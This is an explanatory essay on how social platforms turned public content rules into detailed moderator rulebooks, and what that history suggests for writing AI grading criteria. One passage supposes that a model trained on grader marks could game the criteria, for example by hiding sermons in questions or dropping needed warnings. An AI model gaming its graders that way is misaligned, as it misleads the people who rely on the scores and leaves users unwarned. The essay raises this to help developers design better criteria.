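# How social platforms turned public rules into moderator instructions, and what this teaches writers of AI grading criteria

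## What moderator rulebooks are and how they became known

Content moderation means deciding which posts, pictures and videos may stay on a website where the public can publish. On large social platforms, paid reviewers, also called content moderators, do much of this work. They look at posts that users have reported and decide whether each one breaks the rules. Those rules exist in at least two versions. The platform publishes public rules for its users, such as Facebook's Community Standards, and gives reviewers internal guidance, a longer set of instructions on how to decide particular kinds of post.

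In early 2012, Facebook told its users that it would remove anything "inappropriately sexual". The media scholar Tarleton Gillespie pointed out in Social Media Collective's *The dirty job of keeping Facebook clean* (2012) that a freelancer checking hundreds of items an hour cannot do much with that phrase. The manual for those freelancers was more specific. They were to remove any obvious sexual activity, even where hands or clothes hid the naked parts, and to treat cartoons and art the same way, but to allow kissing and groping.

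Platforms have been writing instructions for moderators since at least 2006. Developers of AI models now do similar work when they turn their written policies into criteria that a person or another model can use to grade an answer. The moderators' rulebooks are a long record of platforms attempting this and revising the text when it failed. Much of that record is public only because somebody leaked it.

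### The layers of a platform's rules

Facebook's rules are the best documented, and they have more than two layers. The top layer is the public rules, which the company has published in much fuller form since 2018. Beneath them is the internal guidance, first called the Abuse Standards and later the Implementation Standards. By 2020, according to The New Yorker's *Why Facebook Can't Fix Itself*, this was a constantly changing wiki with twenty-four headings, each holding dozens of subcategories, technical definitions and links to further material. Only moderators and selected employees could open it. The public rule on graphic content began with a promise to remove content that glorifies violence. The internal version listed several dozen kinds of image, including "toddlers smoking", that reviewers were to mark as disturbing and leave up. The internal text therefore defined the public words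 and also added an outcome, the warning label, that readers of the opening promise would not have expected.

A supplement called the Known Questions tells reviewers how to read the Implementation Standards in particular cases. The New Yorker's reporter found that it contained an important exception to the hate speech rules. Facebook itself used both names when it answered a recommendation from the Oversight Board, the outside body that reviews some of its content decisions.

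Moderators also work from confidential lists. The New York Times' *Inside Facebook's Secret Rulebook for Global Political Speech* (2019), first printed the December before, draws on leaked files to describe what may be the most consequential one, a spreadsheet naming every group and person that Facebook has barred as a hate figure. Reviewers had to remove any post that praised, supported or represented someone on it. Sana Jaffrey, who studies Indonesian politics, told the newspaper that spotting a banned name or logo is easier than judging when political views are dangerous. With a list, someone other than the reviewer makes that harder judgement, earlier and out of sight, and a user who has read every public rule cannot know whose name is on it.

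The authority of training slides is uncertain. Facebook told The New York Times that its slides were for training only, but moderators said they consulted them every day. If the moderators were right, they were applying simplifications made for training as if they were the actual rules.

The last layer is the review tool, the screen where the reviewer records a decision. In 2012 Facebook's contractors could "confirm" a report, which deleted the post, "unconfirm" it, which left the post up, or "escalate" it to someone else. YouTube's reviewers in 2006 had four buttons, according to a history of moderation by the journalists Catherine Buni and Soraya Chemaly (Type Investigations, 2016): approve a video, restrict it to adults, remove it, or remove it and penalise the account. The buttons count among the rules because a distinction in the rulebook has no effect if the reviewer has no way to record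 it. In June 2009 YouTube's policy team wanted to keep up a video of Neda Agha-Soltan, a young woman shot dead during protests in Iran, although it broke the rule on gratuitous violence. They had to write an exemption for newsworthy material and get an engineer to build a warning screen, both of which took less than a day.

The tool also limits what anyone can later learn about a decision. In one case, two moderators removed a post that an exception allowed, and Meta, Facebook's parent company, told the Oversight Board that it could not explain why they had removed it. Meta did not require moderators to record any reason beyond the category they chose.

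Dave Willner, an early moderator who became head of content policy, wrote most of Facebook's first full rulebook. By 2018 several dozen employees, mostly young engineers and lawyers according to The New York Times, were meeting every other Tuesday to settle new guidelines, sometimes after consulting outside groups. The newspaper found the rules scattered across slides and spreadsheets from different parts of the company, with no master file. This is hard to reconcile with The New Yorker's account, which describes a single wiki. Facebook may have consolidated the files between the two reports, or the reporters may have seen different parts of the same system.

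### From one page to a rulebook

Facebook opened in 2004 with few codified rules. Charlotte Willner, who joined in 2007 and moderated content, remembered about a page of guidelines. *The New Governors*, a 2018 law review article by the legal scholar Kate Klonick that draws on interviews with former platform staff, records her saying that "Feel bad? Take it down" was most of her training. The page listed things to delete, including Hitler and naked people. *Facebook's secret censorship rules protect white men from hate speech* (Angwin and Grassegger, 2017) reports that the bottom of the page told reviewers to take down anything else that made them uncomfortable.

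Dave Willner, Charlotte's husband, complained that nobody had written down the reasons for the entries on the page, though he did not think the entries were wrong. He used the list and his own experience of reviewing about 15,000 photos a day to work out the list's apparent logic, then wrote rules that followed from it.

The accounts of when this happened do not quite agree. The New Yorker, Type Investigations, and Angwin and Grassegger all have Willner at Facebook in 2008. Klonick has him joining the moderation team in November 2009, but she also dates the formation of his group to late 2008, so the earlier year is the safer one. The reported lengths of the text vary more:

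| Date | What the figure describes | Length | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | The list of things to delete | One page | Angwin and Grassegger |
| 2009 | First draft of the Abuse Standards | About 15,000 words | Klonick; Type Investigations |
| 2013 | The rulebook when Willner left | 15,000 words | Angwin and Grassegger |
| 2018 | The internal rules for moderators | Over eighty pages | Klonick |
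| 2018 | All the files that one employee leaked | More than 1,400 pages | The New York Times |
| 2020 | The Implementation Standards wiki | About 12,000 words | The New Yorker |

Some of this is probably one remembered number attached to two different years, since all three reports of 15,000 words draw on interviews with Willner. The page counts are easier to explain. Fifteen thousand words over eighty pages is fewer than 190 words a page, which is plausible for a manual full of charts and sample pictures, and the 1,400 pages include slides and spreadsheets that the other counts leave out. My best reading of the table is that the core text stayed about the same size for a decade while lists, slides and supplements were added around it. Willner supported this in 2020, when he told The New Yorker that, as far as he could tell, most of what he wrote had not changed much.

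The internal rules also came first. At both Facebook and YouTube, the public rules began as a summary of what moderators were already doing. Facebook had no public Community Standards when Willner joined the team. Jud Hoffman, who arrived as global policy manager at about the time of the first draft, had to consolidate the internal rules and publish a set for users. Klonick notes that the internal text partly informed the public one. YouTube's reviewers worked from a single folded sheet in the summer of 2006 and from a six-page booklet by that autumn. They marked up the booklet constantly, and it gained new bullet points every few weeks. The company's first clear rules for users followed in 2007.

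### Who applies the rules

A single page of guidance based on gut feeling works tolerably well when its readers have similar instincts. In 2008 Willner was one of twelve full-time moderators at Facebook, and most of the early moderators were recent graduates in California who resembled the site's main users. That changed in January 2009, when, by Klonick's account, Facebook opened an office in Dublin and began to send moderation work to outside firms. In 2010 it added a team in Hyderabad, India, through an outsourcing partner. The shift was gradual. Hoffman told Klonick that outside firms handled only a small subset of reports in 2010, and that employees and contractors in Hyderabad, Austin and Palo Alto still did most of the work. YouTube had expanded to Dublin and Hyderabad around 2008, as one of its first moderators, Julie Mora-Blanco, recalled to Type Investigations.

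By 2012 Facebook was also using freelancers hired through oDesk, an online marketplace for casual work now called Upwork. Front-line moderation later spread to the Philippines, Mexico, Turkey and Eastern Europe. Facebook had about 4,500 reviewers in early 2017 and around 15,000 by the end of 2018, most of them on contract. Moderators told The New York Times that they had eight to ten seconds per post and felt pressure to get through about a thousand a day. Facebook replied that it set no quotas and allowed ample time.

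Klonick gives three reasons why the rules grew much more detailed: there was far more content, the users came from all over the world, and so did the reviewers. The third probably matters most for anyone writing instructions, because Willner's rules had to replace the background that the first dozen moderators had shared without noticing.

Facebook sorted its reviewers into three tiers. Tier 3 reviewers, who typically worked in call centres, did most of the daily work, handling reports of content such as nudity, insults and attacks on religion. Tier 2 supervised them, checked samples of their decisions, and handled urgent reports such as suicide threats. Tier 1 consisted mostly of lawyers and policy staff at headquarters. Escalation means passing a case up to people who may use more context or wider exceptions. Much of this description comes from one anonymous Tier 2 supervisor who worked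 at Facebook until 2012, so the details apply to that period.

The tiers differed in their power over the rules as well as over posts. Gillespie noted in 2012 that a team inside Facebook discussed grey cases and could revise the rules as a result. Front-line reviewers were the first to encounter gaps in the rulebook but, according to The New York Times, had few ways to report them.

### Where the evidence comes from

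Facebook, Pinterest, Twitter, Reddit and Google all refused to give Type Investigations copies of their internal moderation guidelines, past or present. Staff and contractors had signed non-disclosure agreements. The evidence is therefore an uneven mixture of leaks, memories and, more recently, Meta's answers to the Oversight Board.

The first large leak came in February 2012, when an oDesk worker gave the news site Gawker a document called Abuse Standards 6.1. The Independent's *Pictures of crushed limbs are OK* described the source as a disgruntled Moroccan employee. A version 6.2 soon followed. Gillespie presumed that Facebook itself had supplied it, whereas Klonick treats both versions as leaks from a moderator. Klonick also cautions that the documents were oDesk's approximation of Facebook's rules, written for oDesk's workers. Willner has said that the leaked sheet contained some minor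 misinterpretations and errors, so its exact wording is weak evidence of Facebook's own rules. The general structure is more reliable, because Klonick found the training documents that leaked five years later to be very similar.

Those later documents reached The Guardian in May 2017. The Guardian's report, reprinted in The Irish Times as *Facebook’s secret rulebook on sex, terrorism and violence*, counts more than a hundred manuals, spreadsheets and flowcharts, all given to moderators within the previous year. The material was Facebook's own, and the company confirmed some of the rules when reporters asked. A month later, Angwin and Grassegger published more training documents for ProPublica, an investigative newsroom. ProPublica redrew the slides, and Facebook said the wording might have changed slightly since. One of the rules was no longer in force. These documents are good evidence that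 Facebook taught its reviewers a rule, but weaker evidence of how long the rule lasted.

The New York Times files have the clearest provenance. An employee who thought that Facebook had too much power and made too many mistakes passed on the 1,400 pages, and the company confirmed that they were authentic, though it had updated some of them. Leakers and journalists both choose what to show, and they have reason to choose the strangest rules. A reader's dismay at a rule is also not much evidence that a better one was available. In a 2017 commentary on the Guardian documents for Data & Society, a research institute, Gillespie argued that no guidelines this detailed could look good in public, because the material they have to sort is ugly.

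TikTok's rules have leaked too. In September 2019 The Guardian obtained guidelines that divided banned material into two categories, according to China Digital Times. Robitzki's *Forbidden Tibet Memes* reports that moderators deleted some posts, while others stayed up but reached very few people. It also reports that TikTok's owner, ByteDance, replied that the documents were out of date. Six months later, The Intercept published *TikTok Told Moderators to Suppress Posts by “Ugly” People and the Poor*, based on further internal documents. Someone whose post is hidden but not deleted may never notice, so users could hardly have worked out this part of the rulebook from their own experience.

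For YouTube and Twitter, this report relies on people's accounts instead of documents. Mora-Blanco worked at both companies, and Nicole Wong, a lawyer who helped set YouTube's early policies, spoke to Klonick. Gillespie interviewed platform policy staff for his book *Custodians of the Internet*. Interviews give the reason somebody wrote a rule, which a leaked slide cannot. But they depend on people describing their own work from memory, often several years later.

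The Oversight Board is a different kind of source. It is separate from Meta and funded by an independent trust, according to Global Freedom of Expression's *Explicit AI Images of Female Public Figures* (2024). It decides whether particular posts should stay up after a user appeals or Meta refers a case, and Meta can also ask it for advice on a policy (Meta, 2023). Its rulings on individual posts bind Meta unless carrying them out would break the law. Its recommendations are not binding, but Meta has promised in *Oversight Board recommendations* to answer each one publicly within 60 days.

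The Board's decisions record Meta's own explanations of its internal guidance, which makes them more reliable on a given point than any leak. However, the Board exists to review significant and difficult cases. Its decisions can show that an instruction failed, and sometimes how, but not how often reviewers applied it correctly.

### The same task at an AI developer

A behavior specification is a document in which an AI developer sets out how its model should behave. Some of its instructions, of which one might be to take care with medical questions, will be as open to interpretation as Facebook's phrase about sexual content. To check whether the model complies, the developer needs criteria. A criterion is a single statement that an answer either meets or fails, such as "the answer tells a user with sudden chest pain to call an ambulance". The person or model that applies the criteria is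 the grader.

The specification then corresponds roughly to the public rules, the criteria to the internal guidance, and the grader to the reviewer. The reasons for writing the detail down also carry over. A developer may need a great many answers graded by people or models that did not write the policy and cannot ask its writers about it. A grader that is itself a model may read the word "careful" according to its own habits, much as the new teams in Dublin and Hyderabad did with a page written in California.

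The comparison between content moderation and AI grading is inexact. A moderator judges a stranger's post, often without knowing how the people involved are related, whereas a grader can usually see the question along with the answer. A faulty moderation rule leaves the wrong posts up or takes the wrong ones down, but if a developer trains its model on the grader's marks, a faulty criterion can change how the model behaves in conversations that no grader sees.

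Willner had the page of deletions and was seeing thousands of photos a day before he wrote his framework, and the public rules came afterwards. A developer that starts from a published specification works in the opposite order, so its staff will write the detailed rules without cases like the ones Willner had unless they first read many real answers.

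## Replacing judgement words with observable features

The core of Charlotte Willner's training was "Feel bad? Take it down", which gave moderators an aim but left each decision to their own reactions. It was an open standard, an instruction that leaves the judgement to whoever applies it. Legal theorists call this a "standard" and contrast it with a rule, which depends on facts that anyone can observe. In Klonick's example, "don't drive too fast" is a standard and a speed limit of sixty-five miles an hour is a rule. The Willners and Nicole Wong called their early guidelines rules, though Klonick thinks "standards" would be more precise. Facebook's one-page list mixed the two, since it covered both whether a person in a photo was naked, which anyone can see, and whether the photo made the reviewer uncomfortable, which only the reviewer knows.

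### What each form costs

Setting a speed limit means choosing a number, which requires learning about roads, brakes and accidents. Enforcing it then takes little more than a measuring device. "Don't drive too fast" takes no research to write, but every driver and every court has to decide what it means on a wet road at night. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) analyses this difference in economic terms: rules typically take more work to create, and standards take more work to interpret and apply. Kaplow distinguishes the two by whether an instruction gets its content before or after people act. The amount of detail is a separate question, so a long document may still consist mostly of open standards.

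The more often reviewers apply a rule, the more time it is worth spending on drafting it. By 2016 Facebook's users were reporting more than a million items a day. A rule that saved one second on each of a million reports would save reviewers about 278 hours a day, or nearly 35 eight-hour shifts.

Making a rule easy to enforce makes it less accurate. A speed limit of sixty-five is over-inclusive because it punishes someone who drives at seventy on an empty road in clear weather. It is also under-inclusive because it permits sixty in thick fog, and a driver who knows the limit can stay just below it whatever the conditions. An open standard avoids these problems if a sensible person applies it, but it leaves room for what the legal scholar Mark Kelman, whom Klonick quotes, called "arbitrary and/or prejudiced enforcement". A police officer might judge the same speed too fast only for certain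 kinds of driver. Klonick also cites Schlag's *Rules and Standards* (1985) on this conflict, which lawyers were debating long before any platform had to choose between the two.

Most instructions fall between the two forms. The Legal Theory Lexicon (2004), an online reference work, uses the minimum age for a US president as its example. "Thirty-five" is a hard rule. If the constitution said "adult" instead, the rule would be softer, because people could argue about the ages between twelve, which clearly fails, and twenty-five, which clearly passes. Someone who rewrites a moderation manual is usually moving its instructions toward hard rules by degrees, and can stop at any point.

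### Why the platforms moved to rules

Dave Willner's early drafts for Facebook still relied on open standards. He remembered policies like "Take down all the bad things", which left moderators to decide what was "mean", "racist" or "bullying". He came to see these words as value judgements. If you tell forty college students to delete all racist speech, he said to Klonick, "they are not going to agree with each other about what's racist". Even students with similar backgrounds would disagree, so the problem existed before Facebook sent any of the work abroad.

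Growth made the problem much worse. An open standard works only if the people who enforce it roughly agree on what its value words mean. Twelve colleagues in one office can reach that agreement by talking, but thousands of contractors on several continents cannot. Kelman wrote that a rule needs no such continuing dialogue and can be applied even by someone "who shares no sense of community with his fellows". He was writing about law, but the point applies fairly well to Facebook, which needed freelancers to make decisions without that dialogue.

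YouTube changed in a similar way. In mid-2006 it had sixty workers reviewing everything users flagged. Uploads rose from twenty hours of video a minute in May 2009 to forty-eight hours two years later, and the company began to outsource the work. Precise rules, many of them drafted as exceptions to earlier ones, slowly replaced the more tailored judgements about gratuitous violence.

Willner called the change of method "ultimately a form of technical writing". He explained that you cannot tell people to delete photos with ugly clothes in them and have to say "delete photos with orange hats in them". Reviewers who disagree about what is ugly can agree about orange hats, except when the colour is borderline. But the new instruction also removes photos of attractive orange hats and leaves up photos of ugly coats. It still depends on a value judgement, that orange hats are ugly, which the writer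 now makes once for all reviewers. This makes decisions more consistent, but it also means that every reviewer repeats the writer's mistakes.

The leaked Abuse Standards 6.2 of 2012 applied this method to gore. Reviewers looked for internal organs, bone, muscle or tendons instead of deciding whether a picture was too gruesome. Crushed heads and limbs were acceptable "as long as no insides are showing". Two people could probably apply this rule to the same photograph and agree, but it would allow some horrifying pictures and remove a harmless one of a surgeon repairing a tendon. Mixing the two methods did not work well either. When a training list in India ended with a general "feel bad" clause, wrong removals rose within a day or two.

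### Counting the details of a threat

In September 2012, Facebook told its users, "You may not credibly threaten to harm others." A reviewer can't easily tell whether one angry sentence from a stranger is credible, so Jud Hoffman's team replaced the word with four details to look for: time, place, method and target. If a post specified any three, Facebook would remove it and, where appropriate, notify the authorities. Abuse Standards 6.2 listed the same test as one of four grounds for treating a threat as credible. The others covered threats against heads of state or specific police officers, threats against people who had already faced assassination attempts, and bounties for someone's death, so the number of details mattered mainly for threats against ordinary people.

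Each of the four details is either present or absent, which gives 16 possible patterns. One pattern has all four details and four have exactly three, so 5 of the 16 trigger the test. The other 11 have two or fewer details and do not trigger it.

The table shows this count for two examples from the 2012 document and four from the guidance leaked in 2017, as The Independent reported them.

| Statement | Details present | Count | Facebook's answer |
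|---|---|---|---|
| Stabbing Lisa H. at the frat party (2012) | Method, target, place | 3 | Credible |
| Blowing up the planet on New Year's Eve (2012) | Method, time, target, perhaps place | 3 or 4 | Not credible |
| "Someone shoot Trump" (2017) | Method, target | 2 | Delete |
| A call to stab and frighten "the Zionist" (2017) | Method, perhaps target | 1 or 2 | Delete |
| "I hope someone kills you" (2017) | Target | 1 | Leave up |
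| Advice on how to snap a woman's neck (2017) | Method | 1 | Leave up |

The count gives the official answer for Lisa H. and the last two rows. The separate ground for heads of state explains the Trump example. The post about "the Zionist" must have been deleted for a reason other than the count.

The threat to blow up the planet has enough details to pass, but the manual calls it not credible because a threat must also be "not impossible to carry out". A reviewer needs no training to see that one person cannot blow up the planet. But whether a writer could carry out a threat to blow up a parliament at noon on Friday depends on who they are and what they own, and the reviewer can see neither. The reviewer therefore still has to judge credibility, which the test was meant to make unnecessary.

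Checking a post for listed features still takes some interpretation. If a post says only that its writer will "get" Lisa H. at the frat party, it gives a target and a place but no method. Reviewers will count either two details or three, depending on whether they think the party also specifies a time.

Tim Grant, a forensic linguist who analyses threats for the police, told The Independent that nothing in the 2017 slides struck him as completely wrong. Experts do use the specificity of a threat to judge how likely someone is to act on it. But he worried about the idea that simple criteria could be enough, and he expected reviewers' decisions to vary a lot. The advice about snapping a neck seemed to him "quite a specific threat". The count does not reflect this, because a method described at length scores the same as a single verb. Grant pointed out that for every school shooter there may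 be 100 or 1,000 people who post similar material and never act. A checklist based on the text alone is unlikely to separate the two groups, so the best defence of the count is that it makes reviewers consistent, which was Willner's stated goal.

*Facebook rules at a glance* (Ortutay, 2018) reported that, under the revised test Facebook published in April 2018, a threat needed a target and at least two other details. That reduces the triggering patterns from 5 to 4, because time, place and method are no longer enough without a target. The published wording, reproduced by Gizmodo Australia, also limited a targeted place to "city or smaller". The planet is now too large to count, which a reviewer can check without thinking about explosives. Unfortunately, the limit also excludes a threat against a whole province.

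The later public policy, Meta's *Violence and Incitement*, contains no such count. It bans threats of deadly violence against anyone, and credibility is decisive mainly for threats of less severe injury against public figures and some groups. For veiled threats it again uses a checklist, which requires one sign of a threat and one sign from the context. Meta refined this language partly in response to the Oversight Board, according to Meta's *Content Targeting Human Rights Defender in Peru*. One acceptable sign from the context is that local expertise confirms a risk of imminent violence. This is still a judgement, but the policy now assigns it to someone with relevant knowledge.

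### Art and bullying

Willner found art and nudity among the hardest subjects to define. He told Klonick that "there are no art pixels" that you can find in images people consider beautiful or uplifting. He got round this by noticing that reviewers seldom needed to know whether something was art, because most art breaks no rule. The question comes up only when a picture already meets the definition of something banned, such as nudity or violence, and somebody thinks it should stay up anyway. Facebook could therefore treat art as an exception to particular bans without defining it for the whole site.

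The 2012 documents replaced judgement words with observable features unevenly. The ban on sexual activity included cartoons and art, while the ban on graphic violence exempted hand-drawn images but covered realistic digital fakes. The Independent reported that by 2017 the nudity rules made an allowance for "handmade art". A reviewer can often see whether a picture is handmade, so the rules used that as an observable substitute for artistic merit. The allowance therefore covers a crudely drawn nude but not a nude by a great photographer.

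Bullying is difficult for a different reason. It has a reasonably clear traditional definition, which Hoffman summarised as a difference in social power between two people and a history of contact. A teacher who knew both children could establish these facts, but a reviewer looking at a reported post cannot, so Facebook had to assume either that they were present or that they were absent.

Hoffman's team generally settled on a substitute. Facebook took down a post if a private individual reported it and said that it was about them and that they didn't like it. A reviewer can apply this rule in seconds. But it also lets any private individual remove an unwelcome remark, even a fair one, and it doesn't help a victim who is too frightened to report. Hoffman was "positive" that people used it to game the system, and years later he still did not know whether the team had made the right decision.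 Meta still uses a similar test in its current policy, which protects private adults from threats of minor violence when they report the threats themselves.

Platforms have tried to limit gaming by keeping the exact tests secret. Facebook (2017) said that it did not always share the details of its policies because it did not want to encourage workarounds. Kaplow found that people adjust their conduct to a rule when they can easily work out how it applies to them. Secrecy removes this advantage of rules, because users cannot adjust to a three-detail test they have never seen.

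### Rewriting "the answer is not preachy"

Suppose that an AI developer wants its model not to lecture people, and somebody writes the criterion "the answer is not preachy". Forty graders would disagree about "preachy" much as Willner's forty students would about "racist". A version based on observable features might read:

1. Unless the user asked for moral advice, no sentence says that the user's plan is right or wrong.
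2. The answer does not warn about a risk that the user has already mentioned.
3. Any other warnings take up one sentence at most, and come after the information that the user requested.

A user might ask what to pack for a solo winter hike and add that friends have already mentioned the cold. An answer that opens with a paragraph on the selfishness of solo hikers rightly fails the first and third tests. But an answer that asks "Have you thought about how your family would feel?" may pass all three, although many readers would find it preachier than a plain warning. The third test also penalises a useful answer that spends two sentences on avalanches. A grader still has to decide whether "you shouldn't go alone" is a moral verdict or practical advice.

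If the developer trains a model on these marks, the gaps matter more. The model could learn to phrase its sermons as questions, or to pack five warnings into one very long sentence. It could also learn to leave out warnings, which would always pass the second and third tests but leave the hiker unwarned about avalanches. Facebook could hope that users would not discover its tests, but secrecy doesn't protect a developer in this way, because training favours whatever answers score well, even if the model never sees the criteria.

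The developer can block the silent answer with another criterion, such as "the answer mentions avalanche risk if the route crosses steep snow". Somebody who knows about winter hiking has to write that criterion, and it doesn't help with a question about tattoos. The insinuating question is harder to exclude with a list of features. The developer could instead ask people to read a sample of the answers that passed and answer the original question of whether each one is preachy.

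## Defining protected groups and combining categories

People who disagree about what is racist can usually agree on whether a post names a race. Facebook based its hate speech rule on facts of that kind. In 2017, a reviewer had to find a listed form of attack in the post and then check whom it targeted. ProPublica's *Facebook's Uneven Enforcement of Hate Speech Rules*, from late that year, lists seven forms of attack: calls for violence, calls for exclusion, calls for segregation, degrading generalisations, dismissing, cursing and slurs.

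For the second check, Facebook kept a list of protected characteristics and forbade attacks based on them. The training documents that ProPublica obtained in June 2017 listed eight: race, sex, gender identity, religious affiliation, national origin, ethnicity, sexual orientation, and serious disability or disease. Techdirt (2020) reproduces a second list, of unprotected categories: social class, occupation, continental origin, political ideology, appearance, age, religions and countries. According to *Facebook's Hate Speech Rules Make 'White Men' a Protected Group* (Huddleston, 2017), Facebook regarded the unprotected traits as less central to a person's identity.

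Listing "religions" and "countries" separately from "religious affiliation" and "national origin" let reviewers distinguish an attack on Islam or France from an attack on Muslims or French people. Leaving continental origin unprotected is harder to defend. Taken literally, the lists protected Nigerians but not Africans, unless the reviewer treated "African" as a race.

### Every descriptor had to qualify

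People often describe the target of an attack with more than one word, so reviewers needed to know what to do when one word came from each list. Facebook's answer was that every descriptor had to be a protected one. In logic this is an AND. Let A mean that the post contains a listed attack, and let P(d) mean that descriptor d is protected. A post that described its target with n descriptors was hate speech only if this was true:

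A AND P(d1) AND P(d2) AND … AND P(dn)

With two descriptors, and assuming that the post does contain an attack, there are four cases.

| First descriptor protected? | Second descriptor protected? | Hate speech? | Example of a target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | White men |
| Yes | No | No | Black children |
| No | Yes | No | Radicalized Muslims |
| No | No | No | Rich lawyers |

In one training slide, Facebook asked reviewers which of three groups it protected: female drivers, black children or white men. The correct answer was white men, because race and sex were both on the protected list while age and occupation were not. The Week's *Facebook teaches its censors to protect 'white men' from hate speech* pointed out that the same reasoning protected Irish women but not Irish teens. The rule did not weigh the number of protected traits, although Huddleston guessed that two outweighed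 one. White people were protected on the basis of race alone, while black female drivers would have had no protection despite having two protected traits.

Because an AND rule requires every term to be protected, adding a descriptor could not increase the protection that Muslims had, but a single unprotected one removed it. After a terrorist attack in London in June 2017, Clay Higgins, a US congressman from Louisiana, wrote a Facebook post calling for the killing of "radicalized" Muslims. "Kill them all," he wrote. Reviewers left the post up because it targeted only a subset of Muslims. The older test for credible threats would probably not have caught it either, since Higgins named a target but no time, place or method. A month earlier, the Boston poet Didi Delgado had written "All white people are racist". Facebook removed that post and disabled Delgado's account for seven days.

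The rule also depends on whether an adjective narrows the group. "Radicalized" in Higgins's post limits it to some Muslims, while "lazy" in "the lazy Irish" insults everyone Irish. A reviewer who counted "lazy" as a second, unprotected descriptor would leave up a post about "the lazy Irish" because of the added insult.

### Two other ways to combine traits

Facebook could have replaced the AND with an OR, covering a group if any one of its descriptors was protected. Or it could have told reviewers to decide whether the writer was attacking people because of the protected trait. The table shows the results of applying Facebook's rule and these two alternatives to the same posts, using the 2017 lists. Higgins's and Delgado's posts are real, and the others are invented for comparison.

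| Post | Every descriptor protected (Facebook's rule) | Any descriptor protected | Attack is because of the protected trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| A curse on white men | Remove | Remove | Remove |
| A racial slur against black children | Leave up | Remove | Remove |
| "Female drivers are idiots" | Leave up | Remove | Probably remove |
| Higgins on "radicalized" Muslims | Leave up | Remove | Disputed |
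| Delgado on white people | Remove | Remove | Probably remove |
| "Corrupt Italian politicians are scum" | Leave up | Remove | Leave up |
| "Rich lawyers are scum" | Leave up | Leave up | Leave up |

An OR rule, which protects a group if any of its traits is protected, would rightly protect black children but wrongly protect Italian politicians. Almost everyone has a nationality and a sex, so a writer who mentions either while insulting a corrupt minister or a violent gang would break the rule. Fourteen of the listed traits describe people, which makes 91 possible pairs. Facebook's AND rule, which required both traits to be protected, covered 28 of them, and an OR rule would have covered 76. The 48 additional pairs each join one protected trait to one unprotected trait, and neither rule can protect only some of them.

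The "because" test can, and it gives the most sensible results in the table, but its column is also the only one that contains "probably" and "disputed". Higgins could say that he was attacking terrorists, and a critic could answer that he would not have written the same about radicalized members of any other religion. A reviewer with ten seconds cannot settle that. This is the same trade-off between open standards and rules, and the AND makes some sense as a substitute that is easier to apply. If the writer names nothing about the targets except their race and sex, there is little else the attack could be about. If the writer also mentions that they are children or drivers, the attack could be about that instead. The substitute fails because people who are only annoyed by children seldom mention the children's race.

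### The reasons Facebook gave, and Citron's objection

A person familiar with the decision told ProPublica that subgroups such as female drivers had not seemed especially sensitive, and that the default was to allow speech. Facebook also said it wanted to apply consistent standards worldwide. Monika Bickert, its head of global policy management, said the policies "do not always lead to perfect outcomes" because Facebook serves a global community whose members have very different ideas about what people may share.

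Global consistency is a good argument against the "because" test, which reviewers in Dublin and Hyderabad would apply differently. It doesn't favour the AND rule over the OR rule, since both are equally mechanical. The only stated reason that favours the AND rule is the default of allowing speech, but the person who described that default was thinking of female drivers, and it is harder to defend when the targets are Black children.

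Danielle Citron, a law professor then at the University of Maryland, objected that Facebook had adopted a colour-blind idea of equality that would "protect the people who least need it". American law permits preferences such as affirmative action to remedy discrimination, whereas Facebook set out to defend all races and sexes equally.

The slide combines two separate features of the rule. One is the AND, which explains why black children had no protection. The other is symmetry, meaning that exchanging one race for another, or one sex for the other, never changed the answer. White children had no protection either, and black men had as much as white men. Citron's complaint about colour-blindness is mainly about symmetry, so replacing the AND with an OR would not have addressed it.

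The rule also harmed some users because, as written, it required reviewers to treat an insult to men like the same insult to women. Facebook took down a post that read "Men really are trash" and defended the removal to ProPublica as a response to a "gender-based attack". *Men Are Scum* (2019), an interview study in the *International Journal of Communication*, describes women who say that Facebook censored them and who became part of a movement named after the phrase. Their accounts are claims about individual removals, so they don't show how often such removals happened.

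### Patches for migrants and for age

When large numbers of Syrians began to arrive in Europe, Facebook had to decide whether migrants were a protected group. Immigration status was not on its list of protected characteristics, and full protection would have restricted much of an ongoing political argument. The company created a middle category for migrants, "quasi-protected". Reviewers were told to remove calls for violence against migrants and generalisations that dehumanised them, but to leave up calls to exclude them and generalisations that were only degrading.

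Facebook used part of speech to separate degrading language from dehumanising language. Its guidance forbade comparisons to filth or disease "when the comparison is in the noun form", so a user could call migrants "filthy" but not "filth". The distinction has some logic, since the noun describes what people are and the adjective describes a condition they might be in. Reviewers can tell the two apart, but a migrant who reads the post may not feel the difference.

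*Hateful conduct*, Meta's published rules with tracked changes, sorts attacks into tiers by severity. Immigration status counts as a protected characteristic only in Tier 1, the most severe.

| Version | "Migrants are filth" | "Migrants are filthy" |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance leaked in 2017 | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Early revision of the published rules | Forbidden (Tier 1) | Allowed (Tier 2) |
| February 2024 | Forbidden (Tier 1) | Probably forbidden, as a claim of bad hygiene (Tier 1) |
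| Since January 2025 | Allowed (Tier 2) | Allowed (Tier 2) |

The distinction between noun and adjective therefore seems to have closed in favour of migrants by 2024, and then closed the other way.

Facebook changed its treatment of age sooner. ProPublica reported late in 2017 that Facebook had added age to the protected characteristics in response to the June article. The published rules of 2018 at first left it out, and a later revision protected age only when it was "paired with another protected characteristic". In effect, reviewers ignored the age word when it appeared with a protected trait. Black children gained protection, but a post insulting teenagers in general stayed up. Other unprotected traits still removed protection when combined with a protected one. ProPublica noted that an attack on poor children, beautiful women or Indian taxi drivers was still acceptable.

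By 2018, Facebook's published rules went further for the most serious attacks, which it called Tier 1. They protected people who shared one protected characteristic, and also subsets of such a group unless the post described the subset as having committed violent or sexual crimes. This is an OR rule with an exception, so a reviewer of Higgins's post would have to decide whether "radicalized" describes people who have committed violent crimes or only people with extreme beliefs.

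By February 2024, Meta was also offering "some protections" for traits such as occupation when a post mentions them with a protected characteristic. Female drivers therefore gained some protection, though the public text does not specify what kind. The same version contained another exception to Tier 1, for groups "representing less than half of a group". Taken literally, this could undo the earlier fix for black children, who are fewer than half of black people in many countries. Meta presumably intended the exception for posts about "some" members of a group, and applies it that way in its internal guidance. But the wording shows how a new exception can reopen a gap that an earlier fix had closed.

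### The 2020 reweighting

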